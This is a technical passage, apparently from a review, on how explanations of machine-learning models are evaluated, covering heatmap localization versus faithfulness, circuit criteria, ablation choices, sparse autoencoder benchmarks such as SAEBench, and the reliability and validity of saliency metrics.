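- *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the heatmap's total heat that lies inside.
- *Intersection over union* divides the area that the highlighted region and the outline share by the area they cover together. If a tumour covers 400 pixels, the heatmap highlights 600 and they share 200, the score is 200/800 = 0.25.

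For attributions on tables or text, testers may calculate the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the importance that people assigned to each feature. For written explanations, they often count the words and phrases shared with a reference text, which penalises an explanation that makes the same point in different words.

Comparison with a supposedly known answer is very common. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 sources for it, more than for any other group of metrics, although that number includes artificial data as well as human annotations. Human annotations have several weaknesses. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image can score well without any access to the model. An outline of the object also leaves out background that a model may have good reason to use, such as the water around a boat, which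 may help people recognise the boat too.

When no annotations exist, some researchers compare explanation methods with each other. They may treat an established method, often Shapley values, as the reference, or take broad agreement among methods as a good sign. In the small model, if a tester used either P or Q as the reference, the other would get a correlation of −1, the worst possible score. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a warning from Kumar and colleagues that checking one method against another may just pass on the assumptions they share. A new method that improved on the reference would also get a lower score for each improvement.

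### When a true explanation should look wrong

Nauta and colleagues insist that none of these scores measures correctness. They use an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow is correct, but it would score badly against an outline of the animal.

A coherence score depends on both whether the model reasons as people do and whether the explanation reports that reasoning accurately. Nauta and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' argument that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model rather than the explanation. High coherence would be good evidence of correctness only if the tester already knew that the model reasoned like a person, and people often want an explanation in order to find that out.

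Pinto and Paquette, however, defend coherence in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, where they arrange the properties in a hierarchy. They argue that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that it can't be intelligible unless it is plausible, because people make sense of things by fitting them to what they know. They also use coherence to diagnose problems with models. If an explanation is faithful but implausible, something is probably wrong with the model, which may have learned noise in its training data. Their example is a model that predicts a student is disengaged because the student did well on a problem.

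The diagnostic argument seems right, provided that someone has tested correctness first. Once there is good evidence that the heatmap of the snow is correct, its low coherence is a useful warning about the classifier. Low coherence can also occur because a model has learned a real pattern that experts don't yet know about. For example, a model of protein interactions may have learned such a pattern, and its explanation would look wrong to biologists until they checked.

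The claim that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible seems too strong. "The classifier called this dog a wolf because of the snow" is surprising, but anyone can understand it. If implausible explanations were unintelligible and therefore useless, explanations that expose faulty models would be useless too, which contradicts the diagnostic argument. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that people understand an explanation faster when it fits what they know, and need more evidence when it doesn't.

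A developer can raise a coherence score by changing either the explanation method or the model. Changing the method so that its heatmaps always highlight the animal would only make it misleading. Nauta and colleagues cite Gilpin and colleagues, who consider it unethical to optimise explanations in a way that hides a model's undesirable features. Changing the model is more defensible, since a classifier that relied on the animal would be better. But if training the model differently produces better-placed heatmaps, the developer still has to check whether they have also become more faithful.

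### Better localization without a clear gain in faithfulness

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* tests this on 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined the tumours. The researchers trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to identify the tumour type. The first was trained only to classify. The second was also trained to produce consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps, so that flipping or cropping a scan would flip or crop its heatmap in the same way. This extra training never used the tumour outlines, so any improvement in localization was a by-product.

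The researchers repeated the experiment on five splits of the data and kept each patient's scans together, so that no network was tested on patients it had trained on. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Relevance mass accuracy (higher is better) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
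| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization scores rose for all three types of tumour. The faithfulness results were mixed. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and a third metric, which divides the scan into 70 regions and removes the hottest first, did not change. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the typical variation between the five splits.

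The split result may be due to a change in the second network's general confidence rather than in the heatmaps. If that network gave higher probabilities on partly erased images, its insertion and deletion scores would both rise, which counts as better for insertion and worse for deletion. Here both rose by 0.05. For one type of tumour, meningioma, both fell, insertion from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion from 0.69 to 0.41. Running both tests on each network with the pixels in random order would help to separate a change in the heatmaps from a change in general confidence.

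The results for pituitary tumours show why poor localization is hard to interpret. Both networks identified these tumours with over 94% accuracy, yet the hottest pixel lay inside the tumour in only 7% of scans with ordinary training and 13% with consistency training. The heatmaps may be wrong, but earlier work on the same dataset found that the type of tumour can be predicted from the rest of the image, partly because of how people selected the slices. If the networks use such clues, a faithful heatmap should fall mostly outside the tumour, and moving it inside would make it less faithful.

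The experiment compares only two models, using one dataset, one type of network, one explanation method and one random seed, so it can't establish how localization and faithfulness are related in general. But localization clearly improved in this case without a clear gain in faithfulness, so measuring localization is not a safe substitute for measuring faithfulness.

The paper advises researchers to limit claims to the property measured, report localization and faithfulness separately, and directly measure any property the training was meant to improve. Its own experiment falls short on the last recommendation. The extra training aimed at consistency under flipping and cropping, but the paper illustrates this with a few pairs of heatmaps and gives no score for it.

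## The same properties applied to circuits and learned features inside models

When two models give the same outputs for different reasons, looking inside them may be the only way to tell them apart. *Mechanistic interpretability* research does this, mostly on language models. Two of its main forms of explanation are circuits and sparse autoencoders. A *circuit* is a part of the network that researchers say carries out a particular task. A *sparse autoencoder* re-describes the network's internal activity as a few active features. Researchers judge both by several separate properties, often using familiar names for different tests.

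### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts who receives something in an unfinished sentence. One example mentions a trip to a shop by Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between word positions. Wang and colleagues identified 26 that together find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other.

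They measured performance, F, as the average difference between the model's *logits* (raw scores) for the right name and the wrong one. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56. To get F(C) for a circuit C, they switched off the heads outside C. They then proposed three criteria.

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of parts of C.
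- *Minimality*: for every part v of C, there should be some set K of other parts of C for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

The small lending model, 0.7·max(*a*, *b*) + 0.3·*c*, shows that a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose three parts of a network each pass on one feature. The circuit {*a*, *c*} is faithful because it scores 1, the same as the full model. But removing *a* from both lowers the circuit's score to 0.3 and leaves the model's at 1, a gap of 0.7. Adding *b* makes the circuit complete. The larger circuit is still minimal, because removing *a* changes the score once *b* has been removed.

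Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1%. Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but choosing heads one by one to widen the gap produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score.

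They also tried a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it was the better explanation by that criterion alone. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

Even a circuit that passed every test would be complete only in a limited sense, because the experiments left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, running throughout. The model cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

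### Backup parts

When Wang and colleagues switched off the three heads that normally output the name, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They identified eight of these as backups, which the simpler circuit left out, and suspected that the model developed them because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network.

Testing one part at a time will not reliably find such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every such test of the intact model. In the lending model, the second proof of income looks as irrelevant as the applicant's favourite colour until the first proof is removed.

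Gong and colleagues therefore score each candidate by how much its importance grows:

growth = (effect of removing it after the main parts have gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

On GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit cut the incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since Wang and colleagues had also found the backups by first removing the main heads. The new method also requires the researcher to know the main heads already. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% figure fell to 40%, worse than chance.

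Whether an explanation should include dormant backups depends on what it is for. An explanation of how the model normally picks the name can mostly leave them out, but anyone who plans to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit needs to know about them, because the backups may keep the behaviour going.

### How switching a part off changes the score

Switching off part of a model, or *ablation*, requires a replacement value, just as deleting an input feature requires a baseline value. *Zero ablation* sets the part's output to zero. *Mean ablation* uses its average output over a set of inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its output on another input. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information about who gave what to whom but kept the grammar.

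Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, including the replacement value. The other five are how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole parts or the connections between them, which word positions to include, whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it in a corrupted run, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

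Miller and colleagues then retested the 26-head circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness score, while using resampled activations instead of averaged ones tended to lower it. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model's did.

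The circuit's score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentage was calculated. Suppose the model scores 4 and 1 on two sentences and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found large differences between individual sentences, so they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

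Some disagreements between ablations are more informative. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny model, built from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it, which makes the connection seem essential. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, because resampling treats the position information as given. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. This seems right, so a faithfulness score is incomplete without a description of the ablation.

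The choice of ablation method matters more in some cases than in others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which tests a way of training models so that fewer connections carry a behaviour, chose circuits using resampling and then rescored some of them with mean ablation. On a task of completing code documentation, one model's circuit still scored 0.92, while those of two other models scored 0.00. Sensitivity seemed to grow with the number of connections switched off. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of how models learn to add one to every sum, got the same result from three kinds of ablation. That experiment switched off only the heads it had identified, which is a smaller disturbance than switching off everything outside a circuit.

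A high score can also come from an undemanding ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that resampling made good scores much easier to get but produced "qualitatively unsatisfying" circuits, and that mean ablation produced much more complete ones.

### Newer tests under the old names

Some later papers define completeness more narrowly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts faithfulness on a scale from the fully ablated model, ∅, to the intact one:

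faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The completeness test removes the circuit and checks whether performance falls to the level of the fully ablated model. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a similar removal test and calls the property "necessity (completeness)".

These tests remove the whole circuit at once, whereas Wang and colleagues' criterion covers removing any subset of it. The difference matters when a backup depends on the rest of the circuit. Suppose the bank requires a clean repayment record (c) and either of two proofs of income (a or b), so that the score is c·max(a, b). The circuit {a, c} scores 1, and removing it leaves only b, which scores 0, so the circuit is perfect by the newer definitions. But if only a is removed, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 1, which is the worst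 possible result on Wang and colleagues' criterion.

The definition of minimality has changed too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures it as the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains. This measures only size, and a small circuit can still contain useless parts. *Circuit Condensation* includes a stricter check for the indirect-object task. In five of the seven cases where the circuit was small enough to test every subset, a smaller circuit was also faithful.

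### Sparse autoencoders and the usual proxies

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It takes the model's activity at one point, a list of numbers x, and encodes it as a longer list h in which nearly every entry is zero. It then decodes h into an approximation of the original, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

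‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|hⱼ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in h, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of h is called a *latent*, and researchers hope each one will represent a single concept, such as legal terminology.

Most researchers have judged new designs by how well they reconstruct x with a given number of active latents. One measure of reconstruction is *loss recovered*. The tester puts x̂ into the model in place of x and compares three prediction errors:

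loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal error, H* is its error with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its error with x set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 95%. This score also depends on the choice of ablation. If the tester replaced x with its average instead of zero and the error rose only to 4, the same autoencoder would score 80%.

Sparsity and reconstruction correspond roughly to compactness and output-completeness. An autoencoder could be perfect on both and still be useless for understanding the model. With unlimited latents, it could assign a separate latent to every possible activation x, so that a single active latent would reconstruct x exactly.

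### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains on these proxies carry over to other measures. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on two small language models, and scored each autoencoder on eight measures in four groups.

- *Reconstruction*: loss recovered, reported alongside sparsity.
- *Interpretability*: a language model describes a latent from examples, then uses the description to predict which other passages activate it.
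- *Concept detection*: *sparse probing* tests whether one or a few latents can identify a known concept. *Feature absorption* looks for gaps, such as a latent for words starting with S that fails on some of them because more specific latents have replaced it.
- *Disentanglement*: four measures test whether someone can change one concept without disturbing others. For example, RAVEL tries to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. *Unlearning* removes knowledge of biology, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) removes an unwanted cue such as gender from a classifier of professions, and *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) checks that deleting one class's latents harms the detection of that class alone.

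The gains did not carry over reliably. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested groups of latents so that general concepts come first, had a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than two other designs. But at the usual levels of sparsity it did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The proxies still had some value, since the original design had the worst reconstruction and also did badly on most other measures. Larger autoencoders had better reconstruction and interpretability scores but worse absorption, although Matryoshka's absorption worsened only slightly.

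### Do the wider measures work?

Two of Matryoshka's five wins, those on SCR and TPP, now look doubtful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited most of the measures in SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to create. When the tests deleted 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder got a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained ones, even at the usual setting of 10 latents. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

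The case for Matryoshka autoencoders still holds, because artificial data provide separate evidence for it. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activity from 16,384 known features. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered these features best, although they reconstructed the activity poorly. Matching pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When the features overlapped more, their reconstruction improved and their recovery got worse, which suggests that they were exploiting the overlap. These data assume that every feature is a fixed direction in the model's activity, which may not be true of real models. But sparse autoencoders make the same assumption, so it can't easily explain their failures on these data.

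SAEBench is also too noisy for comparing similar autoencoders, which researchers often do. Chanin found that its measures ranked four very different autoencoders in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four variants of one design, the average correlation was 0.08. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish those variants, and four of the seven measured reconstruction.

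In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to scrambling a model's weights. They trained autoencoders with one part fixed at, or close to, its random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, while fully trained ones scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. High scores on measures that hardly distinguish the two are weak evidence that full training has found the model's real features.

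However, none of these autoencoders was entirely random. In one version, each latent's direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, it could have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to its starting direction, so the latent could still learn a good deal. The result is better evidence that the measures fail to detect large differences in learning than that they give noise high scores.

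### Criteria from the philosophy of science

The measures so far come from engineering practice. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start instead from a case where two research teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. They ask what would justify preferring one mechanism over the other, and look for *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

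An explanation must first be valid, which means it concerns the model itself, refers to real things inside it, gives a chain of causes and makes testable predictions. A valid explanation is then judged by virtues drawn from four traditions.

- *Bayesian*: accuracy is how probable the explanation makes the observed data, precision is how sharply it commits itself to particular predictions, and the prior is how probable the explanation is given background knowledge. Accuracy divides into descriptiveness, for observations taken singly, and co-explanation, for how well the explanation links them. Precision divides into power and unification in the same way.
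- *Kuhnian*, after Thomas Kuhn: besides accuracy and unification, these are consistency (no contradictions), simplicity and fruitfulness (success on new data).
- *Deutschian*, after David Deutsch: the explanation is falsifiable and hard to vary.
- *Nomological*: it appeals to general laws.

Most of the virtues have formulas. For an explanation E and observations x₁, x₂ and so on, co-explanation is

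log [ P(all x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E) · …) ]

If two events each have probability 0.5 and E implies that they always occur together, their joint probability is 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the co-explanation is ln 2, or 0.69. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase log P(all x | E) − k(E), where k(E) is its complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods on a three-level scale. Clustering similar inputs fails to give causes. Sparse autoencoders do better, but some latents hardly affect the model's behaviour, so researchers can adjust them freely. Circuits give causes but do poorly on co-explanation, unification and general laws, because researchers usually study them one at a time. *Compact proofs* rate highest. This method turns an explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and a good explanation allows a tighter bound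 with less computation. Nobody yet knows how to make the method informative for much larger models.

The framework is more useful as a list of neglected questions than for measuring explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the virtues may overlap, that the list may be incomplete, and that the field has no settled measure of simplicity, one of the three virtues they consider most important. They rate whether each method takes account of each virtue, rather than scoring particular explanations. The formulas also require the probability of the data given the explanation, which a list of 26 attention heads does not provide.

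### What happens to the six properties

The table gives the nearest test for each of the six main properties.

| Property | Circuits | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | minimality, as Wang and colleagues define it | recovery of known features |
| Completeness | faithfulness and completeness | reconstruction |
| Consistency | overlap between examples or discovery methods | overlap between training runs |
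| Continuity | scores on reworded prompts | none in SAEBench |
| Compactness | share of connections | number of active latents |
| Coherence | no standard test | automated descriptions, in part |

Research on circuits tests correctness and completeness under different names. A circuit faithfulness test keeps only the circuit and compares its output with the full model's, as a sufficiency test does with a rationale. The newer removal test for circuits corresponds to comprehensiveness. In Nauta and colleagues' terms, both tests mainly measure output-completeness. The original minimality criterion is closer to correctness, because it requires each part of the circuit to make a difference in some situation. Circuits have an advantage over surrogates because their parts belong to the model, but a faithful circuit may be only one of several routes to the same output.

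For circuits, consistency also includes whether different examples of a task use the same parts of the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks and five models, along with whether a circuit is specific to its task, which resembles contrastivity. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, a median of 89% of each example's circuit belonged to the task's common circuit. But with the same discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but their median overlap was only 4%.

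Agreement between discovery methods was worse. The circuits that two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%. The method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start.

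Researchers seldom test continuity directly. The closest evidence comes from small changes to the task. Miller and colleagues found that the 26-head circuit was more faithful for one order of the names than for the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took a circuit found on sentences with two people and tested it on sentences with three. The circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.07 to −0.62, but the first score was already so poor that the drop is little evidence about good circuits. Neither test checks whether the discovery method would find a similar circuit for the reworded sentences.

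Compactness is the easiest property to apply to circuits and learned features, but it is still hard to decide what to count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer the length of the shortest description to the number of active latents, partly because it makes autoencoders less likely to split one concept into many.

Coherence is the least tested of the six. SAEBench's interpretability score comes from a language model judging its own descriptions, so it measures whether a latent is easy to describe. No human participants check whether the descriptions make sense to them. The closest explanatory virtue is the prior, under which agreement with background knowledge is evidence that an explanation is true. This is reasonable when the knowledge is about how neural networks work, but riskier when it is about how a person would do the task, since a model may do it differently.

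## Whether the scores measure what their names say

Chanin found the faults in SAEBench by testing the measures themselves, as psychologists routinely do with questionnaires. Nobody can measure a person's anxiety directly, so a psychologist who writes an anxiety questionnaire needs indirect evidence that it measures anxiety. Evaluators of explanations have the same difficulty, because they rarely know the correct explanation of a model.

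*Reliability* is how consistent a test's results are, for example when the same person takes it twice. *Validity* is whether the test measures the quality it is named after. Height is easy to measure reliably, but it would not be a valid measure of anxiety. Researchers often check validity by comparing tests. A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other tests of the same quality, so two anxiety questionnaires should put people in roughly the same order. It has *discriminant validity* if its results do not merely duplicate those of tests of different qualities. If questionnaires on anxiety and shyness always put people in the same order, the scores would give no reason to treat the two as separate qualities.

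These ideas turn the complaint that property lists fragment evaluation into two testable questions. The first is whether metrics of the same property agree. If they don't, a heading such as "faithfulness" covers several scores that may not be comparable. The second is whether metrics of different properties give different results. If they don't, the list includes the same property under more than one name.

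### An edge detector that scored well on faithfulness

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues made an early attempt to answer the first question. They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and explained its outputs for 10,000 test images. They used four heatmap methods: sensitivity analysis (the size of the gradient), gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the layers) and a version of SHAP. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier.

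They scored the heatmaps on single deletion (one pixel at a time), where a high correlation is good, and on two forms of incremental deletion.

- *Top-first deletion* removes the most relevant pixels first. A large average drop in the model's output is good.
- *Bottom-first deletion* removes the least relevant pixels first. A small average drop is good.

The methods' rankings were nearly opposite under the two orders of deletion. On top-first deletion, gradient times input came first when deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. On bottom-first deletion, edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. A metric that puts an edge detector near the top is not measuring faithfulness well. This is evidence about validity, even though nobody knew the correct heatmaps.

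Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, edge detectors give low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, such as a blue sky, and replacing part of such an area with an average colour destroys little information. Second, SHAP and gradient times input give negative numbers to pixels that count against the predicted class, and bottom-first deletion removes the most negative pixels first. The classifier was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against its prediction could hardly raise its confidence. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, these methods did better than random deletion.

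To measure reliability, Tomsett and colleagues checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order on every image. They used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means random rankings. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for top-first deletion with the average colour. Part of this agreement came from the edge detector's consistently low rank, and alpha fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. With random colours instead, it fell to 0.13. For single deletion, alpha never exceeded 0.18.

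Even with alphas this low, a metric can rank the same method first on most images. If a metric compares only two methods on many images, alpha is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the usual winner wins. An alpha of 0.48 means that the same method wins on 85% of images, and the 0.65 threshold requires 90%. Tomsett and colleagues ranked four or five methods, so this is only a rough guide.

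Average scores can also be precise even when alpha is low. Over 10,000 images, the average deletion scores had very narrow confidence intervals. The metric may therefore be adequate for comparing two methods over a whole dataset, but poor for deciding which of two heatmaps to trust for one patient's scan. Low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed, since one method may really be more faithful on some inputs than on others. In the small lending model, the attributions P and Q differ for an applicant with both proofs of income but are identical for an applicant with only one.

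The next table shows how strongly the metrics' scores correlated across images, for each method separately.

| Pair of metrics | Sensitivity analysis | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single and top-first deletion | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single and bottom-first deletion | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Top-first and bottom-first deletion | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
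| Top-first deletion with two replacement colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics were not measuring the same thing. The table supports this, but its signs are easy to misread. A low score is good on bottom-first deletion, so agreement with the other metrics should produce a negative correlation unless the sign was reversed, and they do not seem to have reversed it. If they did not, the second row shows weak agreement, and the 0.77 for SHAP in the third row shows strong disagreement. This is probably because some images lose their predicted class under almost any damage, which makes both drops large whatever the heatmap looks like. The correlation then reflects how fragile the image is.

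Tomsett and colleagues caution that results from one classifier show only that such metrics can be unreliable. Later work gives a better idea of how often they are.

### Reliable metrics that ask an easier question

Explanation metrics can be reliable. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) applied the same statistic to metrics based on mosaics. A mosaic combines four photographs, such as two of tabby cats and two of sports cars. If the classifier can tell cats from cars, a heatmap for "tabby" should mostly highlight the cat photographs. The simplest metric, precision, is the share of positive relevance that falls on those photographs.

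For a ResNet-50 network, precision had an alpha of 0.88 on mosaics of cats and cars, and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics drawn from 1,000 classes. Fresz and colleagues also scored negative relevance with metrics such as specificity, the share of relevance on the wrong photographs that is negative. On the larger set, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. A smaller network gave less consistent rankings, and its best alpha for precision was below 0.6.

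Mosaics probably give more consistent results because they measure only whether the relevance lies on the right photograph. They also avoid many of the choices involved in deleting features. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) counts at least three adjustable settings in faithfulness metrics, but usually one or none in localization metrics.

Fresz and colleagues point out that reliability does not establish validity. A heatmap that marked a single pixel on the right photograph would get a perfect precision score. The metrics also ranked methods differently, so each metric could be consistent from image to image without agreeing with the others. B-cos, a type of network built to produce its own heatmaps, did well on precision but scored near zero on specificity because it assigned hardly any negative relevance.

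### Agreement in larger comparisons

Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, tests agreement on a much larger scale. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, using photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points). It uses three datasets and three network designs for each type of data, and examines 7,560 combinations in all.

If the metrics of one property agree, the ranks they give a method should be close together, such as 3, 4, 4 and 5, whereas ranks from metrics that disagree might be 1, 6, 12 and 16. Levene's test checked whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ones would.

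On images, they did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, Input × Gradient, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the explanation method and little on the dataset or network.

The 27% figure may understate how often the metrics agreed, because a test on a few ranks can easily miss moderate agreement. But Klein and colleagues used a significance threshold of 10%, so about one test in ten would find agreement even if the ranks were random. For these four methods, the metrics agreed more often than chance would predict, but not often enough to justify relying on just one metric.

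In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found clearer groups of metrics. They applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to models that classify documents, label the words on forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. They calculated rank correlations across eight datasets and four models.

| Faithfulness metrics | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two summaries of deletion curves, sufficiency, faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation | strong correlations with one another |
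| Sensitivity-N | moderate correlations with other metrics, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | weak correlation with faithfulness estimate only |
| Monotonicity, infidelity | no correlation with the others |

The two metrics in the last row, monotonicity and infidelity, failed for identifiable reasons. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as the tester perturbs features in order, and 0 otherwise. Even slight noise broke the pattern, so the score was usually 0. Infidelity gave almost the same score to every method except the two based on attention, so its scores varied too little to show a correlation. Saifullah and colleagues had also implemented infidelity differently from most of the others, by adding noise to the inputs instead of replacing words and image patches.

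The metrics may correlate strongly partly because they share procedures. They grouped features in the same way and mostly used the same baseline values, so any fault in those choices would affect them together. The explanation methods used the same groups and baselines too. Occlusion, which replaces features with baseline values and records the change in output, ranked first on faithfulness. This resembles Q's perfect score on single deletions, where the metric repeated the calculation behind the explanation.

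Agreement between metrics is more informative when they work differently. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each method's explanations into a simple predictor and tests how well it reproduces the model's outputs on new data. Within the same dataset, model and data split, its rankings of the methods correlated at 0.45 with those from faithfulness correlation, a metric that deletes random sets of features. This agreement is only moderate, but it is less likely to result from shared errors in deleting features.

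Metrics can also agree almost perfectly because they share a flaw. The three compactness metrics in LATEC hardly ever disagreed, but all three ignored where the highlighted pixels were. Their agreement would be better evidence that they measure compactness if at least one of them had taken location into account.

### Testing the metrics directly

A tester can check how each metric behaves when the right response is fairly clear, instead of comparing metrics with one another. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for this called MetaQuantus. In its opening example, which compares three explanation methods for a digit classifier, the gradient method ranked first on one faithfulness metric and last on another.

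MetaQuantus tests whether a metric has two properties. The metric should be *resilient to noise*, meaning its results barely change when a tester makes a tiny change to the input or the model's weights that leaves the prediction almost the same. It should also be *reactive*, meaning its results change substantially when the tester scrambles the input or the weights.

Hedström and colleagues argue that testers can assess only reliability without knowing the correct explanations. They are right that MetaQuantus cannot establish validity, since a measure of compactness mislabelled "faithfulness" might still pass both tests. But testers can detect some failures of validity without knowing the correct explanations, as when an edge detector, which ignores the model, scores higher than methods that use it.

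Metrics can also be tested on models whose reasoning is known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four common faithfulness metrics, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation, on explanations taken from decision trees. Accurate metrics should have given these explanations perfect scores. None did so consistently, and the results were highly sensitive to inputs unlike the training data.

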